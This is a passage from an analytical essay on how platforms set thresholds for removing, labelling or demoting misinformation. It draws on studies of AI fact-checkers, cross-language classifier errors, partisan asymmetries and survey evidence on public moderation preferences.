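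Accuracy is also limited because people disagree about the right answers. When Singh and colleagues had their claims independently checked, the new verdicts differed from the original labels in 9.7% of cases, some of which involved contested questions such as the status of Kashmir. In Renault, Mosleh and Rand's *@Grok Is This True?*, Grok and a rival AI service, Perplexity, agreed on only 52.6% of the posts they both judged. In a later version of the paper, cited in Wack and Warren's *Fact-check?* (2026), an older Grok model agreed with a professional fact-checker 57.9% of the time, nearly as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another (59.3%), so engineers can't do much about the remaining disagreement.

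### What happens to the threshold when the penalty is milder

A platform can also leave a doubtful post up but label it with a warning, show it to fewer people, or add friction, such as a prompt to confirm before sharing. If the platform is wrong, the author loses less than with a removal, so it seems reasonable to use these measures on weaker evidence.

However, milder measures also prevent less harm, because a patient can read the warning on a post about a fake cure and still try it. The threshold therefore falls only if the milder measure reduces the harm from a mistake by a larger proportion than it reduces the harm prevented.

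Suppose wrongly removing a post is four times as bad as leaving misinformation up, so that a post should be removed only if it is at least 80% likely to be misinformation. If a mistaken label does a tenth as much harm as a mistaken removal, and a correct label prevents half as much harm as a correct removal, the threshold for labelling is about 44%. If a correct label prevents only a tenth as much harm, the labelling threshold is 80%, the same as for removal.

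In the more hopeful case, the platform should leave posts alone below 44%, label them between 44% and about 88%, and remove them above that. The threshold for removal rises from 80% to about 88% because labelling is now a decent alternative. Speakers benefit because posts between those two thresholds stay up with a label. But people who weigh these mistakes differently will put both boundaries in different places.

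With a lower threshold, a platform also flags more acceptable posts by mistake. In the original million-post example, the lenient setting wrongly flagged ten times as many acceptable posts as the strict one. If each mistaken label does a tenth as much harm as a mistaken removal, labeling posts at the lenient setting does the same total harm to acceptable posts as removing them at the strict setting.

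Friction that applies to everybody can avoid some of this. A limit on how many people a user can forward any message to requires no judgement about whether the message is true, so nobody can be wrongly singled out. But it slows an accurate flood warning as much as a rumour, and a platform still has to decide how much delay is too much.

### When warnings make people doubt the truth

A review by Martel and Rand, cited by Wack and Warren, found that warning labels can reduce both belief in false claims and sharing of them.

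Milder measures may make people more sceptical of everything. In survey experiments by Hoes and colleagues (2024), which Wack and Warren also describe, fact-checks, media literacy advice and news coverage of misinformation all made people less likely to believe false claims, but also made factual information seem less credible. This can happen even if the platform never labels a true post by mistake.

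Labels can also make the unlabelled posts around them seem more credible, as in the experiment by Pennycook and colleagues that Harris cited. The two results are compatible, because general advice to be careful and a warning on one headline give readers different reasons to trust what remains. A platform could have both problems, and counting mistaken labels would not reveal either one.

Extra doubt would matter less if people mostly doubted falsehoods. Wack and Warren collected 47,899 requests from January and February 2026 in which X users asked Grok to check a post. Of the 19,042 posts that Grok rated true or false, it rated 51.4% true. If Grok is roughly right, the posts that users are unsure enough to ask about are about as likely to be accurate as inaccurate.

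Wack and Warren also checked which of these posts displayed a community note calling them misleading. Such notes appeared on 7.0% of the posts that Grok rated false and 1.6% of those it rated true. From these figures, roughly one in five of the displayed notes was on a post that Grok rated true. This share isn't quite an error rate, because Perplexity agreed with only 84% of a sample of Grok's "true" verdicts, and more than a third of the notes on supposedly true posts added context or corrected a detail without disputing the main claim. Still, at least some of these notes were probably mistakes.

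Even a label that the platform never approves can do damage. In October 2025, MSNBC posted a video on X of a large No Kings protest in Boston. A proposed community note wrongly dated the footage to 2017, according to CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025). Only certain users could see the draft, and X's system never approved it, but screenshots spread. Senator Ted Cruz relied on the claim in a post he later deleted, and people accused MSNBC of manipulation. The video stayed up, so a count of removals would not include this harm.

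Wack and Warren suggest telling readers when a doubted post is true, which would silence nobody. Contributors had written 2,981 notes verifying posts in the sample, but X's rules prevented all of them from appearing publicly. But a mistaken confirmation could do more harm than no note, because it would lend the platform's authority to a falsehood.

Better software may also improve the labels. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) had a language model write 1,614 community notes on X over three months. Raters on the left, centre and right found them helpful more often than human-written notes on the same posts. The advantage was especially clear on health claims and small or absent on posts about AI-generated content. Raters can find a wrong note helpful, so this is only indirect evidence of accuracy.

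### Demotion that nobody can see

Demoting a post can affect readers almost as much as removing it, even though the post stays up. Suppose demotion cuts a post's audience by 95%. It then prevents about 95% of the harm that removal would prevent if the post is false, and deprives readers of about 95% of what removal would take from them if it is true. Someone who follows Mill in caring mainly about readers should therefore want to be nearly as confident that a post is false before demoting it as before removing it. Demotion is still better than removal for the post's author, who can send people a link to it.

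An author who doesn't know about the demotion can't do much with that advantage. The doctor who recommended masks in April 2020 might notice that few people responded and conclude that nobody was interested. She wouldn't know to appeal or to publish the warning elsewhere. Hiding a demotion reduces complaints without reducing the loss. The mistake also stays out of Meta's main error count, which covers only removals.

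The dispute in Brazil shows how hard it is to establish what happened. On October 10, 2026, Lula's campaign went to the Superior Electoral Court, alleging among other things that Meta had restricted the sharing of some of his posts. According to Wallace, the newspaper Folha de S. Paulo reported that Meta staff had acknowledged in internal messages that Lula's accounts were restricted compared with those of his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro.

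The court ordered Meta to treat the candidates equally or pay 500,000 reais (about $98,000) a day, and later gave it 24 hours to prove it had restricted neither. Meta denied unequal treatment and blamed technical errors. Prosecutors replied that the errors varied by candidate, and Bolsonaro's campaign complained of unfair treatment too. Nobody has shown that a misinformation rule was involved. But if a sitting president needed a court order to get an explanation, an ordinary user who suspects a demotion has little chance of getting one.

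Platforms could notify users of every demotion and let them contest it. This would help spammers and people who spread disinformation test what they can get away with, which is a fair reason to withhold some technical details. But it is a weak reason to hide the demotion itself, because platforms already notify users of removals, and those notices reveal much the same information.

### What an appeal can repair

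If a platform quickly restores a wrongly removed post, the mistake does less harm, so reliable appeals justify a lower threshold for removal. If appeals halve the average harm of a wrongful removal, someone who would have required 80% confidence that a post is misinformation before removing it should accept about 67%.

How much harm an appeal can undo depends on how time-sensitive the post is. A holiday photo loses little if it is removed and later restored. No Kings got its account back within hours, but by then it had missed the part of the day when it most needed the account.

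Appeals also help only the people who make them, and users who don't know why they lost a post, like many in the Reddit survey by Jhaver and colleagues, may not try. This makes reversal rates easy to misread. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly, and 50 users appeal, 40 of them over wrongful removals. If the platform decides every appeal correctly, it reverses 80% of the decisions it reviews, although 90% of its removals were right. The other 60 wrongly removed posts stay down because nobody appealed.

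The second reviewer also has to be able to spot the first one's mistake. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that Facebook and Instagram users who lose their accounts by mistake can often appeal only to more AI. Meta says people make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts, but it doesn't promise this for every removed post. Software can still be a useful second reviewer if it makes different mistakes from the first. If both systems had learned from the same official advice, they would probably both have rejected the doctor's post about masks.

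A human reviewer might also have rejected the tailor's advertisement, because the reviewer's job is to apply the rule. An appeal can correct a mistaken removal, but the advertisement did break Facebook's ban, so the tailor would lose even a fair and careful appeal. The tailor would need someone with the power to change the rule.

A platform could instead hear the author's side before it removes anything. That would protect No Kings and the sewing volunteers from losing their accounts and groups when they most need them. But it would also leave posts promoting fake cures up during the hearing, and removing them afterwards would not help a patient who has already stopped treatment.

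## Who bears the mistakes, and how do the affected parties rank them?

Letting writers respond before their posts are removed would shift some of the harm caused by mistakes from writers to readers. The total number of mistakes might stay the same, so an overall error rate can't show who is harmed.

### How one error rate can hide two problems

Suppose a platform serves speakers of two languages, and people mostly read posts in their own language.

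| | Language A | Language B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable posts | 9,500 | 9,500 | 19,000 |
| Misinformation posts | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Mistaken removals | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Missed misinformation | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| Share of all decisions that are wrong | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Precision | 73% | 94% | 80% |

The error rate is 2% in both languages, but speakers of language A face nine times as many mistaken removals, and speakers of language B are exposed to nine times as much missed misinformation.

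A single threshold can produce different mistakes in different languages if the software gives higher scores to posts in one language than to similar posts in another. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five openly available systems in eleven languages, using hateful statements that contain no slurs and harmless posts that resemble hate. One system typically gave the harmless posts a score of 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. With the threshold at 0.5, it missed 54% of the hateful statements in French and 25% in Portuguese, and wrongly flagged 42% of the harmless posts in French and 58% in Portuguese. Two of the three authors work for a company that sells safety software. The tests did not cover misinformation, but the same thing could happen with any system that scores posts.

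A platform could correct such a difference by setting a separate threshold for each language, but only if the software can tell hateful posts from harmless ones. A model called PolyGuard scored a random hateful statement above a random harmless post 87% of the time in English, but only 59% in Arabic and 54% in Hindi written in Latin letters, not far above the 50% expected by chance. Larger models did much better than a small one in nine of the languages but hardly any better in these two, so the gap between languages grew as the software improved.

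If a company published only its mistaken removals, the speakers it protected least from hateful posts could appear to be the ones it treated most fairly. Another model wrongly flagged only 20% of the harmless Hindi posts, its lowest rate in any language, but it missed 77% of the hateful ones.

Small differences between groups may also be due to chance. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if a system has the same 10% error rate in ten languages, and researchers test it on 100 posts in each, the highest and lowest measured error rates will still differ by about nine percentage points on average.

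### Errors in less-resourced languages

*Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025) reports a survey of 562 frequent social media users who speak Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil or Quechua. All four languages have millions of speakers but little data for training software. About 58% of the Tamil speakers said a platform had removed or restricted their posts, compared with 22% of the Kiswahili speakers. We can't tell from the survey how many of those decisions were wrong, and frequent users may not be typical. But the researchers also interviewed moderators, who often had to judge posts in dialects they didn't speak.

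Some Quechua speakers avoided removals by posting in Quechua instead of Spanish, because platforms often left Quechua posts unmoderated. This lack of moderation would also leave Quechua speakers less protected from posts promoting fake cures.

Community notes may not fill this gap, because a note appears only after enough people with different views have rated it. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) points out that a small language may have too few raters, even if their views vary enough.

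The people harmed by a moderation error don't always speak the language of the post. During the violence in Israel and Palestine in May 2021, Meta had software for detecting hostile speech in Arabic but none for Hebrew. BSR, a consultancy that reviewed the episode for Meta in 2022, found that Meta wrongly removed more Arabic content per user and probably missed more violations in Hebrew. It found wrongful removals and missed violations in both languages, including missed incitement against Israelis. A missed Hebrew post inciting violence against Palestinians endangers Palestinians, who were also having more of their own posts wrongly removed. Lowering the threshold for removing Hebrew posts and raising it for Arabic ones might have reduced both harms to Palestinians while letting through more Arabic incitement against Israelis.

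### When a neutral rule punishes one side more

American conservatives have long complained that platforms apply misinformation rules mainly to them. Twitter suspended them more often around the 2020 election. MIT Sloan's *Social media users’ actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (2024) reports on a sample of 9,000 users who had posted election hashtags in October 2020. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of those who used a Trump hashtag and 4.5% of those who used a Biden one.

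*Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* (Mosleh, Yang and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation that doesn't require bias. The Trump group had also shared about four times as many links to low-quality news sites. Because many conservatives distrust professional fact-checkers, the researchers also had politically balanced groups of ordinary people rate the sites, with similar results. The Trump group still shared far more low-quality links when only Republicans rated the sites. Seven other datasets, with data from 16 countries, showed a similar association between conservatism and sharing low-quality news.

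This shows that unequal suspensions alone don't prove bias, but the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't prove Twitter was neutral either. The Trump accounts were also more likely to be bots. The nine months included Twitter's mass removal of accounts after the attack on the Capitol, so some suspensions may have had little to do with news links.

Later evidence from X makes it harder to blame fact-checkers for the partisan gap. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, studied English-language community notes, which must be approved by raters who usually disagree. Approved notes appeared on 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats, although Democrats posted more. Raters approved 10.4% of the notes written on Republican posts and 6.8% of those on Democratic posts, the opposite of what we would expect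 if Democratic note writers had simply been targeting Republicans.

Republicans wrote 64% of the flagged posts about the economy but 82% of those about health. Even if enforcement is neutral, a platform that polices mainly health claims will therefore sanction the two sides more unequally than one that polices mainly economic claims.

The group that loses more posts doesn't necessarily suffer more mistaken removals. Suppose two political groups write 10,000 posts each, and misinformation makes up 10% of one group's posts and 2% of the other's. The platform removes 80% of each group's misinformation and wrongly removes 1% of each group's acceptable posts. The first group loses 890 posts, 90 of them by mistake. The second loses 258, 98 of them by mistake. The first group can complain that it loses more than three times as many posts, and the second that 38% of its removals are wrong, compared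 with 10% of the first group's. Yet the platform's error rates are the same for both groups. To make the removal totals equal, it would have to leave up more of the first group's misinformation or remove more of the second group's acceptable posts.

A neutral rule can also silence people without removing anything they write. In *Spiral of Silence* (Bao and Liu, 2025), a theoretical model, a platform removes abusive posts whatever their politics, which gives the remaining posts more readers. Members of the political majority gain more friendly readers, but members of the minority gain mostly hostile ones, so some of the minority stop posting when people strongly dislike the other side. The paper doesn't test the model on misinformation.

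### Similar removal rates, different causes

In *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences* (2021), Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues surveyed 909 social media users about removals they disagreed with. In the previous year, 46% of transgender respondents had lost content, compared with 26% of others. The figure was 34% for conservatives and 25% for moderates. Black respondents were more likely than white respondents to have lost an account (16% against 10%).

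The researchers then read 207 descriptions of what people had had removed. A fifth of the conservatives described posts that the researchers judged clearly false, many of them about COVID-19. A fifth of the transgender participants had posts removed as "adult" content even though they seemed to follow the rules. One had linked to an educational blog about surgery. Black participants more often had posts about racism removed, sometimes for criticizing white people.

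Groups with the same removal rate can need different remedies. Better enforcement could prevent the removal of a transgender user's permitted post. But if a rule does forbid harsh criticism of white people, a user whose criticism is removed has a complaint about the rule itself. Some of the conservatives had the same kind of complaint about COVID-19 rules. Haimson and colleagues were more sympathetic to the complaints about racism, and say they take a "social justice perspective". Their evidence about which posts broke the rules rests on what people said about their own posts, and it doesn't establish which rules were right.

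Some groups suffer from both kinds of error. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent about five million queries to five commercial moderation services. The services wrongly flagged posts about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQ people, including replies to hate speech. They also missed hate speech that avoided the usual words, especially when it targeted LGBTQ people. Moving the threshold of such a tool in either direction would hurt some members of these groups.

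### What the parties ask for

Civil-liberties groups mostly consider wrongful removal the worse mistake, at least for misinformation. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) welcomed Meta's changes in January 2025, including higher thresholds for removing posts and a plan to replace fact-checkers with community notes. FIRE prefers labels to removals because a label adds speech, and it regards governments as the greatest threat to free expression. It discloses that Meta has donated to it.

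The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, agreed at first, writing that "Censorship, broadly, is not the answer to misinformation." It recommended fact-checks and community notes instead. Days later, EFF learned that Meta had also loosened its rules on hateful conduct and condemned the company for allowing more attacks on LGBTQ people. These positions are compatible if people can answer a false claim with a true one but can't remedy abuse in a similar way.

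Fact-checkers worry most about missed falsehoods, though many say they don't want posts removed. When Mark Zuckerberg accused them of bias in 2025, Angie Drobnic Holan, the director of the International Fact-Checking Network, replied that fact-checkers had never removed posts, only added information. That is true of their own role, but Meta also showed posts they rated false to fewer people, so a mistaken rating could still reduce an author's readership.

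Public-health bodies usually rank missed misinformation as the worse harm, because their job is to prevent illness. In a 2021 advisory, the US Surgeon General asked platforms to find "super-spreaders" of health misinformation early and impose clear consequences on repeat offenders, but also warned against confusing unorthodox claims with misinformation. The ranking can change with the leadership. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., whom Instagram banned in 2021 over false vaccine claims, became US health secretary in 2025.

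Election officials have good reason to fear falsehoods that platforms miss, since they can't rerun an election for people who were misled into going to the wrong polling place. But some falsehoods about elections accuse the officials themselves. In November 2020, a California election office reported to Twitter a tweet that alleged fraud in the state's voting, and Twitter labeled it. The office that may have known best whether the claim was true also had the most to gain from suppressing it.

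Advertisers lose little when a platform wrongly silences someone else, but more when their ads appear beside a notorious lie. In 2022 the Global Alliance for Responsible Media, an advertisers' group that has since closed, added harmful misinformation to its list of content unfit for any advertising. Advertisers' concern for their brands covers only part of the harm from misinformation, because a fake cure can hurt a patient without embarrassing a brand. Small businesses that advertise may rank the two mistakes differently, as the tailor selling cloth masks would have.

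Journalists and activists tend to fear removal because they most need to publish during a crisis. In May 2021, some journalists lost their WhatsApp accounts after Meta acted against groups linked to terrorist organisations, and Meta later restored them. BSR also found that mistaken removals left "false" strikes on users' records, which reduced the reach of their later posts and stayed unless the users appealed. In a joint statement published by Human Rights Watch (2022), human rights groups accused Meta of deliberately censoring Palestinians. BSR suggests less sinister causes, such as software that may have misread Palestinian Arabic and a shortage of reviewers.

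Many advocates for minorities refuse to rank the two errors. EFF complains that Meta wrongly removes posts by Arabic speakers, but also that the company had only two moderators who spoke Burmese in 2015, as anti-Rohingya violence was growing in Myanmar. Tamil speakers surveyed by Elswah and colleagues also worried about both misinformation (81%) and platforms removing content (78%). Kiswahili speakers, who had lost the fewest posts, worried almost as much about misinformation (79%) but much less about removals (50%).

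People who lose posts by mistake don't always want less moderation either. Several transgender participants in the study by Haimson and colleagues complained that platforms removed their replies to abuse but left the abuse up. One man's Facebook post announcing that he was transgender disappeared within an hour, which he said reminded him that "trans people don't get a place on social media". Mayworm and colleagues likewise argue that unequal treatment harms marginalised users beyond the loss of their posts. If so, the same mistaken removal can have a higher W for someone who has repeatedly seen it happen to people like them.

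### Should those who bear a mistake decide?

Perhaps the people harmed by a mistake should have the most say over it, since they often understand it better than a company does. EFF describes how Meta's software indiscriminately removed posts containing "shaheed", an Arabic word close in meaning to "martyr" whose sense depends on context. Arabic speakers could have warned the company. Giving the most say to those harmed also discourages people from choosing a policy because someone else will suffer from its mistakes.

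Letting the affected people set the trade-off works best when the same people face both risks. Members of an online support group for cancer patides both write posts and read them. If they choose a low threshold for removing posts, they may lose their own, and if they choose a high one, they may fall for a fake cure. Outsiders have little reason to overrule them, except on behalf of people who never joined, such as the members' children.

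Even a group like this can mistreat some of its members, because its majority may in practice make the decisions. Elswah and colleagues found that adapting rules to local culture made platforms more sensitive to it, but could also stop users from challenging local norms that violated their rights.

The principle is much harder to apply when the people silenced and the people endangered are different. One threshold determines both errors, so the sewing volunteers can't control mistaken removals while cancer patients separately control missed fake cures. Giving either side a veto lets it disregard the other's losses, and if everyone votes, many people with little at stake can outvote a few who could lose a great deal.

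Giving each person influence in proportion to what they could lose can't settle the choice between W and M, though it might seem fairer. Somebody would first have to decide how losing a sewing group compares with abandoning a course of chemotherapy, which is the same choice.

People may also disagree about who is endangered. Someone who believes in the herbal tea doesn't think that reading claims about it puts her at risk, and she would say that removing them is the real danger. A platform that counts her among the people it is protecting has already decided that the claims are false. The platform will usually be right, but someone who doubts the official advice has no reason to accept votes assigned on that basis.

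People also can't speak for themselves if nobody knows in advance who they are. A platform can notify the author of a removed post, who can then complain or join a campaign. A patient who dies after relying on a false claim can't complain, and her family may never learn where she read it. Readers who never saw the doctor's warning about masks are equally unlikely to complain. Platforms that listen only to organised groups will therefore hear too little from readers harmed by either kind of mistake. Patient groups can speak for some of these readers, and surveys of the general public can reach people who might be harmed.

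Another approach is to ask what people would choose before knowing which mistake would affect them. Suppose everyone on a platform has the same chance of losing an acceptable post, and the same chance of being hurt by a missed falsehood. Each person then has a reason to accept the threshold that minimizes expected harm, although someone especially afraid of the worst outcome might prefer a lower threshold.

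That argument is much weaker if people already know they are more likely than others to lose. If a platform's software misclassifies Tamil posts, a Tamil speaker has little reason to accept a threshold that works well on average for everybody else. Groups that suffer more than their share of mistakes therefore have a strong claim to influence how a platform distributes those mistakes, though no group has a good claim to set the threshold alone. Tamil speakers might reasonably ask for more moderators who know their dialects, which could reduce both kinds of error, before being asked to accept more of one kind in exchange for less of the other.

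## What do members of the public prefer?

Surveys can reach readers that no organized group represents. In the United States, most people favor removing a post when researchers tell them it is false or misleading. Far fewer want removal when they have to judge the content themselves and can ask for a warning label instead.

### Posts that people already know are false

In late 2021, Kozyreva, Herzog and colleagues asked 2,564 Americans to act as moderators (*Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation*, 2023). They used a conjoint experiment, in which researchers build fictional cases from several features and set each one at random. In one case, an account with over a million followers might repeatedly deny the result of the 2020 election, and five people die in a violent demonstration that follows. In another, a small account might deny the result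 for the first time, with no consequences.

Because the features vary independently, researchers can compare all the cases with a given feature to all those without it, and attribute the difference in people's decisions to that feature. This is more reliable than asking people whether, say, the number of followers matters to them, since they may not know.

The cases had seven features: who posted, their political party, their follower count, the topic, whether the content was completely false or only misleading, whether it was a first offence, and what harm followed. Each respondent saw 16 cases, four on each topic, and decided for each case whether to remove the posts and what to do about the account.

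| Topic | Chose to remove the posts | Chose to suspend the account |
|---|---|---|
| Holocaust denial | 71% | 51% |
| Election denial | 69% | 49% |
| Claims against vaccines | 66% | 44% |
| Climate change denial | 58% | 35% |

The suspensions include temporary ones. Many of the other respondents (31% to 37%, depending on the topic) wanted to warn the account's owner, so only a minority would have done nothing about the account.

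Harm and repetition mattered most when people decided whether to suspend someone. People were 19 percentage points more likely to choose suspension when the consequences were severe, such as deaths, than when there were none, and 17 points more likely for a repeat offence. The effects on removing posts were smaller, at 9 and 4 points. Whether the content was completely false or only misleading made little difference. This suggests the public may be more willing than many rule-writers to act against content like the headline about the doctor who died after his vaccination, at least once someone has told them it is misleading.

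Kozyreva and colleagues read the results as support for judging moderation by its consequences, but consequences can explain only part of what people chose. If severe harm raised removals by 9 percentage points, and people removed about 66% of the posts overall, they must have removed roughly 60% even when no harm had followed. By the threshold formula, removing a harmless post has no benefit. Some respondents may have been thinking of the harm that such posts usually do, which is reasonable, since a real moderator has to decide before anyone knows the consequences. Others may believe that platforms should remove Holocaust denial whether or not it causes harm.

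The study measures whether people think a rule against false or misleading posts is justified. It does not measure their tolerance for mistaken removals. The researchers told respondents that the posts were false or misleading and what harm followed, so no respondent could remove a post by mistake. A real moderator is rarely sure of either. Someone who chose removal in all 16 cases might still reject a filter that is wrong one time in five.

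The respondents also agreed less on the principle than on the cases. When they had to choose between protecting freedom of expression and preventing the spread of disinformation, 47% chose freedom of expression. In Max Planck Society's *Free speech vs. harmful misinformation*, Stephan Lewandowsky, one of the researchers, called free-speech absolutists such as Elon Musk out of touch with public opinion. That is fair if an absolutist is someone who would leave Holocaust denial up, but nearly half of the sample put free expression ahead of preventing disinformation.

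People who put free expression first were less likely to remove a post if the account had many followers, while people who put stopping disinformation first were more likely to. A large audience raises both W and M, and each group seems to have noticed mainly the harm it already cared about.

### When people have to judge for themselves

Atreja, Hemphill and Resnick (2023), in *Remove, Reduce, Inform*, gave people a more realistic task. They recruited 500 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to rate 368 news articles. Many came from dubious sites, and Facebook's software had flagged others as worth checking, but the researchers didn't tell the raters which were false.

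Before giving an opinion, each rater had to search for evidence about the article and supply a link to that evidence. The rater then scored, from 1 to 7, how misleading the article was and how much harm false beliefs about its subject would do. Finally, the rater could ask platforms to label the article, show it to fewer people, remove it, do several of these or do nothing. Each article received 54 ratings, split equally among liberals, conservatives and everyone else.

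Raters wanted a label in 34% of cases, reduced distribution in 27% and removal in only 12%. A majority favored a label on 104 articles, reduced distribution on 70 and removal on 12. Whenever a majority favored reducing an article's distribution, a majority also favored labeling it, so people apparently regard reduced distribution as more serious than a label. They also regard it as much milder than removal, although a large reduction can keep an article from almost as many readers. The raters may have had a smaller reduction in mind.

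Removal was much less popular here than in the study by Kozyreva and colleagues, partly because many of the articles were accurate. Four journalists used the same scale to rate the original set of 372 articles, and scored about half of them below 3 for misleadingness and about a quarter (92 articles) above 5. But the raters wanted to remove far fewer than 92. The available options probably also explain some of the difference between the studies, because Kozyreva's respondents could only remove a post or leave it alone, and some of those who chose removal might have been satisfied with a label.

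The raters disagreed on many articles. For 146 of the 368, between 30% and 70% of them wanted a label. A majority wanted 12 articles removed, but only one of those removals had more than 70% support. Politics can't explain all of this disagreement, because liberals and conservatives each often disagreed among themselves.

People can agree that a satirical quotation is made up and still disagree about what a platform should do with it. One of the articles came from the Babylon Bee, a satirical website, and quoted Bill Clinton as saying that allegations of sexual misconduct should disqualify a man from public office. Raters gave it an average of 6 out of 7 for misleadingness, but 78% wanted it labeled, 50% wanted fewer people to see it, and 38% wanted it removed.

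The raters did share one principle with the threshold formula, which is to act more readily when more is at stake. Atreja and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the scores. For an article with a misleadingness score of 4 and a harm score of 3, the model predicts that most people will want only a label. If the harm score rises to 5, it predicts that most will also want the article demoted. It never predicts a majority for removal when misleadingness is below 5. The misleadingness scores measure how misleading an article seemed, not the probability that it broke a rule, so they don't directly give a removal threshold.

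A platform that wanted to please as many of these raters as possible would have little reason to remove anything. On average, about 11.1% of raters would disagree with its decision about removal if it followed the majority on every article, and about 11.9% would if it never removed anything. This comparison is misleading for the same reason as the million-post example, in which removing nothing was 99% accurate. It gives a rater who slightly preferred to leave an article up the same weight as one who feared that the article would get somebody killed.

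Atreja and colleagues point out that a platform could instead require a two-thirds majority before it acts, or let a one-third minority trigger action. The higher threshold would help a minority whose posts other people want removed, while the lower one would help a minority targeted by dangerous rumours.

### Why Democrats and Republicans disagree

In the conjoint study, most Democrats chose to remove the posts on each of the four topics. Republicans were almost evenly split on three topics, with a slim majority for removal only on Holocaust denial. Most Republicans chose to leave climate change denial up.

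Republicans were less willing than Democrats to act against the posts, even when Kozyreva and colleagues looked only at respondents with accurate beliefs about the topic. Belief may still explain part of the gap, since few people want to remove what they think is true. Only 32% of Republicans rejected the claim that Donald Trump had been robbed of the 2020 election, compared with 84% of Democrats.

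Appel, Pan and Roberts (2023), in *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts*, designed an experiment to separate three possible causes of this conflict. Democrats and Republicans may disagree about what is false (the fact gap), want to keep falsehoods that help their own side (party promotion), or disagree about whether a platform should remove falsehoods at all (the preference gap).

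In the summer of 2021, the researchers showed 1,120 Democrats and Republicans two political headlines each and told them that fact-checkers had established that both were false. One suited the respondent's party and the other the opposing party. A headline that suited Republicans, for example, claimed that President Biden had violated his own mask mandate hours after signing it.

| | Democrats | Republicans |
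|---|---|---|
| Would remove the headline | 69% | 34% |
| Would report it as harmful | 49% | 27% |
| Consider its removal censorship | 29% | 65% |

Despite the warning, respondents rated about a fifth of the headlines as accurate, and they were more likely to believe the ones that suited their party. So Appel and colleagues repeated the analysis using only people who agreed that the headline was inaccurate. Democrats were still nearly twice as likely as Republicans to want it removed.

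Party promotion was weaker and appeared only among Democrats. They wanted to remove 75% of the false headlines that hurt their side but 64% of those that helped it, whereas Republicans treated both kinds alike. Appel and colleagues estimate that more than half of this difference arose because Democrats found the headlines that helped their side more believable, but the estimate relies on assumptions that the experiment couldn't test.

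Better fact-checking would therefore leave much of the partisan dispute unresolved. Two people can agree that the story about Biden's mask is false and still disagree about whether removing it is censorship. But all of the headlines attacked politicians, and the partisan gap might be smaller for misinformation that benefits neither party, such as a fake cancer cure.

Atreja and colleagues found no significant difference in how often liberals and conservatives wanted platforms to act, but each side was tougher on articles from the other side's sources. For articles from sources without a known political leaning, the two groups' preferences were closely correlated (above 0.9 for every measure), but the correlation fell to 0.55 for removing articles from liberal sources.

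Differences between the studies might explain this. Appel's respondents had to rely on fact-checkers, whom many conservatives distrust, while Atreja's raters looked for their own evidence. Atreja and colleagues collected their ratings in 2020, before Twitter and Facebook suspended Trump in January 2021. By that summer, a question about removing posts may have reminded many Republicans of the suspensions.

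Other evidence also suggests that opinions depend on whose posts seem likely to be removed. Appel and colleagues cite research from about fifteen years earlier in which Democrats were more protective of free speech than Republicans. In 2003 a Democratic member of Congress warned that concentrated media ownership could lead to censorship, and in 2023 a Republican member accused technology companies of censoring conservatives. The preference gap could shrink or reverse if voters take their views from politicians like these, but it will probably last longer if it comes from deeper moral values. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

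Both 2021 studies took place under a Democratic president whose officials were urging platforms to act against false claims about vaccines. A Democrat who supported removing such claims then might support it less now that Robert F. Kennedy Jr. runs the health department.

People also judge a decision-maker by whether they agree with its decisions. Atreja and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which social media users considered expert panels more legitimate than juries of ordinary people. But it mattered more to them whether the panel or jury had reached the decision they wanted.

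### Differences between countries

Americans are unusually tolerant of speech that people elsewhere would restrict, so American surveys are a poor guide to the rest of the world. In October and November 2024, researchers from Munich and Oxford surveyed about 13,500 people aged 16 to 69 in ten countries (Technical University of Munich, *Majority support moderation on social media platforms*, 2025). The countries were the United States, Brazil, South Africa, Australia and six in Europe (Britain, France, Germany, Greece, Slovakia and Sweden).

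In *What People Want from Platforms Isn't What Musk and Zuckerberg Are Selling*, Theocharis, Kosmidis and colleagues (2025) report a survey in which respondents weighed freedom of speech against the harm it might cause. They answered on a scale from 0 (strong preference for free speech) to 100 (strong preference for protection from harm). Country averages ranged from 37.4 in Sweden to 56.3 in South Africa. The United States averaged 42.4, close to Greece, and leaned less towards free speech than Sweden. Answers also varied widely within each country.

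Another question produced a different ranking of countries. The researchers asked people which of two hypothetical platforms they would prefer, on a scale from 0 (moderation has removed all misinformation) to 10 (users can post anything). In every country, most people leaned towards the platform without misinformation, even in Sweden, where people had preferred free speech to protection from harm. More people favored unrestricted posting in the United States than in the other countries.

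The second question makes moderation sound better than it is because it doesn't mention wrongful removals. No platform can remove all misinformation without also removing a great many acceptable posts. Someone who chose 0 may have been wishing for a perfect filter, as almost everybody does, and might choose quite differently if told that the filter would also delete the sewing volunteers' groups.

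Some countries are also divided in ways that averages don't show. Brazil and South Africa had relatively high average support for protection from misinformation, but a notable share of people in both wanted no moderation. A policy halfway between these two positions might satisfy neither side.

Theocharis, Kosmidis and colleagues (2026), in *Ideology and free speech values predict content moderation preferences*, used the same survey to test reactions to a hateful post that called a group "filthy animals". In all ten countries, people who put protection from harm ahead of free speech were more likely to want the post removed or its author suspended. In most countries, people on the right were less likely to want this than people on the left. So the American partisan divide has parallels abroad, at least for hate speech. Misinformation might divide people differently, because it is often harder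 for readers to tell that a post is false than that it is hateful.

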